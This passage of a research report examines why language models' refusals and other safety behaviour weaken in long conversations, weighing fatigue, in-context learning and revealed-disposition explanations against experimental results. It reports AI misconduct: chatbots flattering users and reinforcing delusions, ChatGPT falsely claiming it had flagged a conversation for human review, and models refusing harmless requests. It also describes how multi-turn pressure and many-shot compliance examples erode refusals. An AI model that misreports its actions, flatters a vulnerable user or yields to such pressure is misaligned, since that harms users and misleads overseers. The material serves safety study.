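# Why language models' safety behaviour weakens in long contexts: fatigue, in-context learning or revealed disposition

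## What weakens in a long context, and what are the three explanations?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to decline harmful requests, and the models mostly do so in short conversations, but less reliably in long ones. Suppose a user asks what dose of a prescription drug to take without seeing a doctor. At turn 1, the model declines and suggests a pharmacist. The user argues, then talks about other things for a while. At turn 60, the user repeats the original question, and the model names a dose.

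OpenAI acknowledged this pattern in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, when a person mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, offer an answer that breaks its safeguards. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured what happens when a user keeps pushing for a harmful answer. They tested three models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing the user. An automatic classifier rated 85–100% of first replies safe, but only 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

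In this report, safety erosion means a fall in refusals, or in other trained safe behaviour, as a conversation grows longer. Its cause is disputed.

### What changes during a conversation, and what does not

The context is the text that a chatbot's software gives the model to continue for each reply. It contains the system prompt (instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation), the earlier turns, including the model's own answers, and any documents. A turn is one user message plus the reply, as in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* notice on chat limits for its Bing chatbot. Salmani and Lewis instead number every message from either side, so their "depth 101" is the fifty-first reply.

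Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts, which produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting text well requires predicting the people in it. For example, to continue a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a recommendation for a job they both want, the model needs some representation of the man's goals. Marks et al. call the characters a model can simulate in this way personas. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the model so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. The model learns to refuse harmful requests largely in this stage.

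A base model can play the Assistant without any post-training. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model responded as a helpful assistant too. This is an example of in-context learning, in which examples or other evidence in the context change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Given this result, it is less surprising that a different set of conversations can change how an assistant behaves.

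A model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during a conversation. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) describes models as normally "trained once and frozen", with a prompt's effect gone once the task ends. Liu's own experiment, in which a model edited its weights, is a research exception. The model at turn 60 is the same as at turn 1, so OpenAI's word "degrade" cannot mean that the model wears out. A new chat starts the model from the beginning, and Microsoft relied on this in 2023 when it capped Bing chats at five turns and cleared the context after each session.

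Any difference in behaviour at turn 60 therefore comes from the context and how the model processes it. However, a product can switch models mid-conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Models also usually pick each word partly at random, so a single lapse is weak evidence that safety behaviour has weakened. Some of the first replies in Salmani and Lewis's experiment were already unsafe.

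Fixed weights also offer limited reassurance, because a context can act like a small, temporary retraining. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analysed the transformer block, the layered unit from which nearly all current language models are built. It showed that running the block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without one on slightly altered weights.

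### Three situations that often share a name

People say "long context" of at least three quite different things, and the evidence from one does not carry over to the others.

The simplest kind of long context is a long stretch of text unrelated to the request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on harmful and harmless tasks. The context was padded with up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which were either random or taken from fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

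The same padding also made the models worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero. A model that can no longer do harmless tasks has a general problem with long inputs, so its refusal rate is weak evidence about safety training in particular. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training set off some of the extra refusals.

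A long conversation with a persistent or distressed user adds more than length, because each turn also brings an argument, a plea or a disclosure. Salmani and Lewis tested conversations of this kind and state that their experiment does not isolate length, since the turn count, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers all grow together. Pressure can also weaken safety behaviour in very short conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined medical conversations of three user messages in which the user declares an intention to self-treat. It reports that 61.4% of the conversations with a safe first reply later turned unsafe, most of them at the first follow-up. In conversations that had begun safely, questions about what other people do drew unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for questions about obtaining the drug.

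Emotional content can move a model away from its default Assistant persona even when the user isn't asking for anything forbidden. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the activations of three models (the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes) that tracks how close the model is to that persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. All four kinds of conversation had the same cap on turns, so length is a poor explanation of the difference. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The latest message itself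 depends on the conversation before it.

Another kind of long context is the many-shot context, which holds dozens to hundreds of example exchanges showing one behaviour. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) filled the earlier turns with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering helpfully, some to harmful requests and the rest to harmless ones. When they held the total fixed and varied the mix, compliance with a new harmful request generally rose with the harmful share in three of four models and barely changed in the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. When they held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones, compliance with harmful requests fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B as the context got longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that length itself weakens safety behaviour.

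Real conversations mix these situations. If a model gives a partial answer at turn 20, that answer is in the context at turn 21 as an example of an assistant complying. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions may lead to later ones in this way, though they did not test it.

Safety erosion also differs from persona drift, which is movement away from an assigned or default character during a conversation, because drift can make a model safer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models instructed to play particular characters and found that over long dialogues they moved back toward their default character and became safer. Drift is a safety problem mainly when it starts from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39–0.52.

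### The three readings

People offered versions of all three explanations within days of an early public case. In February 2023 a journalist had a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, described in *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (The Irish Times, 2023; first published in The New York Times). Early on, the journalist asked for the chatbot's internal code name, and Bing politely declined to give it. The conversation turned to Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of the psyche. After about an hour, Bing volunteered that its name was really Sydney and declared its love for the journalist.

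According to **the fatigue explanation**, the model's safe behaviour was genuine, but a long context weakens the control behind it, because giving enough weight to instructions and training becomes harder as other text accumulates. The human comparison is a nurse who snaps at a patient at the end of a double shift but would not have done so that morning.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* post on the first week of testing came close to the fatigue explanation when it said that very long sessions "can confuse the model" about which questions it is answering. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews two mechanisms that later researchers have proposed. One is that, as the conversation grows, the system prompt gets a shrinking share of attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next. The other is that these models lack executive control, the capacity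 to strengthen focus on a task as distractions mount. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds support from practice. It reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. None of this yet shows that a model tires in the sense that experiments on human fatigue measure.

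On **the learning reading**, the model treats the context as evidence about what kind of exchange this is and which replies belong in it. By turn 60 the evidence favours answering, so the model can answer without anything having weakened. Microsoft also offered a version of this explanation in its post, noting that Bing at times tried to "reflect in the tone" of the questions. The journalist wondered whether the talk of dark fantasies had made an unhinged reply more likely. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) formalises the idea as a Bayesian account in which examples update a model's belief in hidden concepts, such as which character is speaking.

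**The disposition reading** holds that the context brings out tendencies that the model acquired in pretraining and that post-training suppressed without removing. On this reading, the tired nurse was short-tempered all along, and the long shift wore away the politeness that had hidden it. The journalist's description of Bing as having "a kind of split personality" leans this way, as does the guess that Sydney's lines came from science fiction in the training data. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

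This reading does not require a hidden agent behind the Assistant. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures. In the first, which they call the masked shoggoth, the underlying model is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the second, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated character and has no goals of its own. Even in the second picture, a model that learned to write every character in its training text can presumably still write the nasty ones. It is harder to say whether a tendency that appears only after sixty turns of coaxing counts as the model's own disposition, and the answer depends on what a disposition is.

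### Why the choice matters

The three explanations differ on what post-training achieved. If the fatigue explanation is right, post-training produced sound behaviour that does not last, and a developer should work on helping the model remember instructions and resist distraction. If the learning explanation is right, post-training produced a strong default that remains open to evidence. Users constantly rely on that openness when they teach a model a format or a task from a few examples, so removing it would make models less useful. If the disposition explanation is right, post-training changed how a model behaves in ordinary use far more than what it is able and inclined to do, and a developer who tests refusals with single questions is mostly measuring that ordinary behaviour.

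Whichever explanation is right, a long context does not have to weaken safety behaviour. It also contains warning signs that can help a model judge later requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent in this way. In OpenAI's own tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

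The three explanations can also all be true at once. By turn 60 the model may attend less to the system prompt than it did at turn 1, so the user's recent messages and the model's own concessions count for more. Those messages may point toward a character who would answer the question, and the model could already write that character before post-training. Lu and colleagues found some support for this last step. In Gemma 2 27B, the one model they checked, the main dimensions along which personas vary were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions. In such a case, weakened control, learning and an old tendency would all have contributed to one reply, in proportions that probably differ between situations. For example, a context with 128 examples of compliance gives a model far more to learn from than random padding does.

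## How much does safe behaviour weaken over many turns, and when does it hold?

The effect of a long conversation on safe behaviour depends heavily on what the user does, and also on which model is replying and what the researchers count. When a determined user applies pressure for fifty turns, the share of a model's replies that are safe can fall by up to 78 percentage points. But models playing fictional characters come to refuse more harmful questions over a hundred turns of ordinary talk.

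### A user who keeps pushing

The 78-point fall comes from Salmani and Lewis's experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, which anyone can download and run. A second copy of each model played a user whose fixed, harmful goal was to get either specialist medical advice, such as a dose, or dangerous information about building weapons.

Salmani and Lewis branched short conversations at every message. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on up to the model's sixth reply. This produced a tree of 2,048 conversations, and they built ten such trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 unbranched ones per model and request and followed each to the fifty-first reply. The table gives the share of replies that Llama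 Guard 4, an automatic classifier, rated safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

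In every row, between two thirds and three quarters of the total decline in safe behaviour happens in the first six replies, and the rest happens over the next forty-five. Salmani and Lewis put the start of the decline at around the second reply.

The share of safe conversations can fall like this even if the model's resistance never weakens. If a model had a 10% chance of giving in at each turn and kept complying once it had, 53% of its conversations would still be safe at the sixth reply and fewer than 1% at the fifty-first. The measured rates are similar at the sixth reply but far higher at the fifty-first, so either refusals resumed in many conversations or some conversations were much harder to break than others.

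Salmani and Lewis have some evidence that the history of the conversation matters as well as the latest message. They ran the same classifier on the simulated user's messages and found that these generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the model's replies became less safe. If the model were reacting only to how harmful the latest message looked, its replies should have become safer too. However, a message such as "And how much of the second one?" can look harmless and still pursue the harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this and conclude only that increasingly explicit requests cannot be the whole explanation. They also warn that they have not shown turn count to be the cause.

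The classifier is another weak point because no human checked its ratings. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that hostile text earlier in a conversation may influence how a classifier scores a later reply. If so, some of the measured decline would come from the classifier's scoring rather than the models' behaviour. As an initial check, they compared scores based on the whole conversation with scores based on the single turn, but they give no figures. The experiment also covers only two requests, so it shows that a large decline can happen in small open models but not how often one happens across harmful requests in general.

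### Early failure, then firmer refusal

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found a very different pattern in larger commercial models. Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B to write harmful requests, then used it as the user in conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It pursued five harmful goals. The same three commercial models judged each reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A conversation counted as a failure if at least two judges gave the same reply 4 or more.

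Four of the fifteen conversations (26.7%) failed. Three failed on the first reply, and the fourth failed on the second, after the attacker presented the refused request as a training exercise. In the other eleven conversations, scores varied in the early rounds and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have detected the persistent bad intent and refused more firmly.

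With only fifteen conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 8% and 55%, even if we assume the conversations are independent. Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of goal and model only once and warns against treating any result as a stable property of a model.

Selection could also explain the late refusals. Owiredu-Ashley ended each conversation at its first failure, so the later rounds include only conversations in which the model had not yet failed. Salmani and Lewis continued after unsafe replies, so their averages at the fifty-first reply include every conversation that had gone wrong earlier. A model with a constant 10% chance of giving in each round would show a steep decline under Salmani and Lewis's method. Under Owiredu-Ashley's, it would fail at different rounds in some conversations and never fail in the rest.

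The other explanation is that the attacker got worse as the conversation went on. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, it stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began to copy its target's polite tone, eventually thanking it for "your thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to do this, but it still declined three times to write an attack, each time against Gemini. The attacker had learned only from single-turn examples, so it may well have been less skilful in round eight than in round one.

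Still, refusals seem able to sustain themselves, just as concessions might. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated user who fell in love with a chatbot and began to talk of joining it in its world. Once the model had given a warning, it kept doing so, and by turn 12 it was urging the user in capital letters to call an emergency line. But a long conversation can make a model more careful only if the model detects what is wrong. In another of the paper's scenarios, a user asked for help starting a commune, which was a cover for founding a cult. All the models did badly, and the one described still gave clear instructions as the conversation escalated.

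### A hundred rounds of ordinary talk

Most long conversations contain no attack. In *Persistent Personas?*, researchers gave seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the role of a fictional character such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000, and generated conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, hobbies and work. In others, the user made everyday requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

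The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and attached a test question at each cut. The answers never became part of the conversation, so a bad answer at round 40 could not lead to another at round 50. This removes one of the main complications in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. The researchers could also ask the same question at every length.

Models stayed in character less well as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was larger when the user made everyday requests. Their answers to personality questions became less like the character's and more like those the same models gave with no character assigned. The decline was smaller in larger models, but even the largest showed some. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the models could still read the character description.

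Results for instruction following were mixed. On general instructions, models with a character improved over the course of an interview until they roughly matched models without one. During everyday requests, they improved at first and then got worse. Models without a character also got worse in the later rounds, and the researchers suggest that jumping between unrelated tasks may have been distracting. On a stricter test of precise demands, such as using four different coordinating conjunctions, accuracy fell steadily during everyday requests and fluctuated during interviews, but most of these changes were not statistically significant.

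Models refused unsafe questions more often as both kinds of conversation went on. At the start, a model in character answered more of these questions than the same model without a character, and the gap closed as the character faded. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat gave a sinister answer to a question about killing someone painfully at the start, but refused outright after 102 rounds. Models also refused harmless questions more often over time, but only in the interviews. The same model playing Mary Sibley at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

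A hundred rounds of conversation therefore don't necessarily make a model less willing to refuse on their own. But the models playing characters started out less safe than usual, so returning to their default made them safer. The unsafe questions were also blunt and came without any pressure, and a model that refuses such a question at round 100 might still give in to someone who spends the next ten rounds arguing.

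### Does drift level off?

A model that is sliding back to its default character has a natural place to stop. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off more generally. They measured how far a model's predictions were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, when both had read the same conversation. At each turn $t$, both models assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

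$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t),$$

where $q_t$ stands for the tested model's probabilities and $p_t$ for GPT-4.1's. It is zero when the two models predict exactly the same thing and grows as their predictions differ.

Dongre and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen model. In one task, the model had to keep writing three bullet points in a formal tone over eight turns while the user asked for something chattier. In another, the models spent around ten turns playing customers who were shopping or booking flights. $D_t$ mostly moved up and down within a band, whereas it should have kept rising if errors simply piled up.

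To describe this, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}.$$

A negative $b$ means that an unusually large distance tends to shrink on the next turn. The distance should then settle around $-a/b$, where the expected change is zero. This value was 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal during the conversation.

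The fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks, because $b$ would come out negative even if the distance varied randomly around a fixed average with nothing pulling it back. A very high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, just as a very tall parent usually has a shorter child. The absence of an upward trend is better evidence, but eight to ten turns are too few to rule out a slow one. In Salmani and Lewis's results, the slow part of the decline comes after the sixth reply and only becomes obvious over dozens more.

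Distance from GPT-4.1 also doesn't measure safety. A model could start giving dangerous answers without its distance from GPT-4.1 changing much, and the distance wouldn't reveal a change if the conversation moved both models in the same direction. The plateau that Dongre and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that models inevitably get worse with every turn, but it doesn't show that refusals level off at an acceptable rate.

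Safe behaviour weakened mainly in the early replies in both experiments, so their curves are more alike than they seem. Salmani and Lewis found a steep fall followed by a slow decline, with most of the total decline within the first six replies. Owiredu-Ashley found early collapses followed by firm refusals, with all four failures within the first two replies. The later part of the curve depends largely on whether the conversation continues after the model has given in, and on whether the user can still press effectively.

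### The same history, opposite effects

Some of the most informative experiments gave different models the same long conversation. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. One of the researchers talked to GPT-5 Instant as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee collect evidence that reality was simulated.

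Nicholls and colleagues then presented this conversation to five other models as if it were their own. Each model received a test message preceded by no history, the first 50 turns or all 116. In one test message, for example, Lee wants to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

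GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even with no history, so it had little safe behaviour to lose. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew. Some of their replies admitted that earlier messages in the conversation had been a mistake and used the established relationship to persuade Lee to get help.

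The same text therefore weakened safe behaviour in some models and strengthened it in others, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on length alone. However, the experiment used a single story and mostly one reply per combination, and the raters knew how much history preceded each reply. The earlier messages also came from a different model. Claude Opus 4.5 might never have let its own conversation reach that point, and recovering from another model's mistakes may be easier or harder than recovering from its own.

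In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one per day, to fifteen models, which wrote their own side of the conversation. The messages came from an imaginary man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He moves gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat what he described as a possible mental health problem.

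Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this view on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 reached it by day 6. All three held it for most of the month. Two versions of GPT-5.1 came to it gradually. Claude Opus 4.1 went along with the user for three weeks, then abruptly changed its approach on day 21. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never reached this view.

These curves mostly show improvement, but the improvement shouldn't be credited to the length of the conversation. The messages also became more alarming, so a model had much clearer signs on day 25 than on day 3. Two models also got slightly worse in one respect, as Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, even as the man's condition got worse.

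Sterna and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a crisis without acting on it. GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the man's messages as a clinical problem by day 21, but it never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. The Claude 4.5 models gave this advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Scoring only recognition would therefore make GPT-5.1 Instant's behaviour look like a late success, although it failed completely on this advice.

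Both of these experiments used invented users, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the real chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from their conversations with chatbots. Newer models wrote the next reply after each of 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, with or without more of the earlier conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the excerpt alone and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

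One possible reason is that the earlier messages contained many bad replies for the model to imitate. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of conversation length by controlling statistically for how often the original chatbot had already shown each behaviour. With this control, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of replies that went along with a delusion by about 4 percentage points, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. The extra messages had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm.

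The control covers only the chatbot's side of the conversation. The added messages also contain far more of the user's own beliefs and distress, so the remaining effect is still not due to length alone. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so the rates describe how models take over conversations that have already gone wrong, and are likely to be much higher than in everyday use. An automatic judge, which agreed with human raters 78% of the time, scored the replies.

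### Evidence from deployed chatbots

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025 but did not give failure rates or say at what conversation length it begins. It did mention that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions.

The best-documented case from real use is Allan Brooks's. In May 2025, over almost a month, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. When Brooks finally realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it falsely replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident (Adler 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that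 ChatGPT cannot trigger such a review or see whether one is under way.

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on parts of the transcript. According to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. This is strong evidence that a deployed chatbot behaved badly throughout much of a very long conversation, but weak evidence that the length made it worse, because a chatbot that flattered people from the first message would produce the same figures. Detecting a decline would require comparing the rates in the first few hundred messages with those weeks later.

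In October 2025, OpenAI added new results to the GPT-5 system card, its report on the model's safety tests. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, and from 51% to 98% on conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that the update cut the rate of unacceptable replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real use. According to The Decoder, the company also claimed that the model was more than 95% reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations.

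The figures from 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI tested giving a model short summaries of worrying signs from earlier context, which improved the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

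These results suggest that developers can make models considerably safer in the conversations where they used to fail. But none of the figures shows how one model's behaviour changes between turn 1 and turn 60. If a model is 95% reliable in long conversations, its safety behaviour weakens with length only if it is more reliable in short ones, for example 99%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

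## Can a language model tire?

A tired person performs worse because of effort already spent, and recovers with rest. Neither is true of a language model, whose weights are the same after sixty turns as after one. The fatigue explanation can still be true in a weaker form, in which a long context, whatever it contains, makes a model less able to act on its instructions and training. Experiments can test that version, and most results so far count against it.

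### What effort does to people

The comparison with humans usually relies on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the classic experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998) sat hungry students in front of fresh cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students who were told to eat only the radishes later gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than students who were allowed the cookies. If the theory is right, a nurse who has stayed polite to difficult patients all night will find it harder to stay polite by morning.

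Larger experiments mostly found little or no effect. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found no clear effect. Dang and colleagues (2021) tested 1,775 people and found a small effect of d = 0.10, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found d = 0.06. At that size, a random person who has just exercised self-control does worse than a random person who hasn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The data from this last study were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of about the size the researchers had expected.

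Prolonged effort does seem to weaken people's self-control somewhat, even if a brief task barely does. Dang and colleagues (2025) had 2,078 people do demanding work for 30 to 40 minutes and found an effect of d = 0.31 to 0.35, which raises the 52% to 59% or 60%. Vohs and colleagues also found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, though only in an exploratory analysis.

Psychologists disagree about why. Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012) proposed that tired people care less about what they ought to do and more about what they would like to do, rather than having run out of some resource. If so, a good enough reason, such as an emergency on the ward, should restore the nurse's patience at once, which could not happen if a resource had run out. This account is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require a resource that runs down. But a context that changes which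 considerations prevail is roughly what the learning explanation describes, so this account lends little support to the fatigue explanation.

### The same transcript, a fresh copy

A language model calculates the probabilities of the next token from its weights and its context. Neither the number of replies it has written nor the time since the conversation began is an input. If a developer gives the transcript of a sixty-turn conversation to a new copy of the model, the new copy assigns the same probabilities to the next token as the copy that wrote the replies. The probabilities are also the same if the user returns after a month. If the developer deletes the earlier turns, the model responds to the next message as it would have at turn 1.

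Human fatigue, by contrast, eases with rest, and a colleague who reads a tired nurse's notes from a night shift does not become tired by reading them.

In a fair replay, the fresh copy must get exactly the text that the first copy had, including any notes the product brought in from other chats and leaving out any earlier reasoning it deleted. Chat software usually stores intermediate results from earlier turns to save time, but these depend only on the weights and the context, so the fresh copy can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Both copies' replies are partly random, so the developer has to compare many from each.

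Some experiments on long conversations have already replayed text to a model that did not write it. Nicholls and colleagues gave GPT-4o a long conversation that a different model had written, and its replies became riskier. GPT-4o had not done any of the work in that conversation, so whatever changed its behaviour was in the text. The same text made Claude Opus 4.5 more careful.

A language model therefore does not tire in the literal sense of depleting a resource. The replay argument does not rule out the weaker claim that a long context overloads the model, because a transcript of 50,000 tokens might overload every fresh copy that receives it.

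### Does attention run thin?

The most concrete proposal for how this overload could work is the dilution of attention. A model contains many attention heads, small units that each decide how much every earlier token contributes to the next step. A head gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into shares:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Attention shares add up to 1, so new text can gain attention only if older text loses it. If every token had the same score, a 500-token system prompt would get 25% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 50,000.

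However, attention scores differ between tokens, and a token's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a model can offset dilution with a modest difference in scores. To keep 25% of the attention in the longer context, each system-prompt token needs about 33 times the weight of an average other token, which takes a score advantage of only about 3.5. Training can in principle teach a model to produce this advantage, so a longer context tends to dilute attention to the system prompt but doesn't have to.

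Dilution also doesn't easily explain why refusals weaken. A chatbot with no system prompt still refuses harmful requests, because post-training changed its weights, which extra text can't dilute. The strongest defence of dilution is that refusing depends on detecting what makes a request harmful. If a user said forty turns ago that they wanted to hurt someone, a model that gives that message little attention may treat a later question as harmless.

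The evidence usually cited for dilution is now fairly old. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 such conversations, the models followed their own instructions less and less as the rounds went on.

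The models also began to follow their partner's instructions, which dilution doesn't predict. A model that is merely following "reply in French" less closely should go back to its default English, but it has no reason to become more joyful. Picking up the partner's style looks much more like learning from the context.

To look for the cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly flat while the model was writing a reply. Uniform dilution would lower the share during replies too, because it doesn't depend on who writes the tokens. For example, a 100-token system prompt's share would fall from 25% to 20% as a reply lengthened the context from 400 to 500 tokens.

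Li and colleagues explain the drop in attention to the system prompt geometrically. In a simplified transformer, the tokens that the model generates stay within a narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, while the user's messages introduce new directions that compete with that range. On this account, the user's text causes the drop, and the conversation's length matters only to the extent that it adds more of that text.

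The evidence is also weaker than its later reputation suggests. The attention plot shows a single head of the 7-billion-parameter model, while the main measurements of drift come from the 70-billion-parameter one, and Li and colleagues say they observed only that the two declines occur together. They then raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, so that with $k = 0.5$ a share of 1% becomes 10%. Both this and repeating the system prompt made the models follow their instructions better, but scores on a general knowledge test fell as the interventions got stronger. This shows that attention to the system prompt affects behaviour, but not that falling attention caused the drift, since strengthening an instruction can help whatever the original problem was.

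### An index of "cognitive fatigue"

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) presents a Fatigue Index that combines three signals and that a developer can compute while a model writes.

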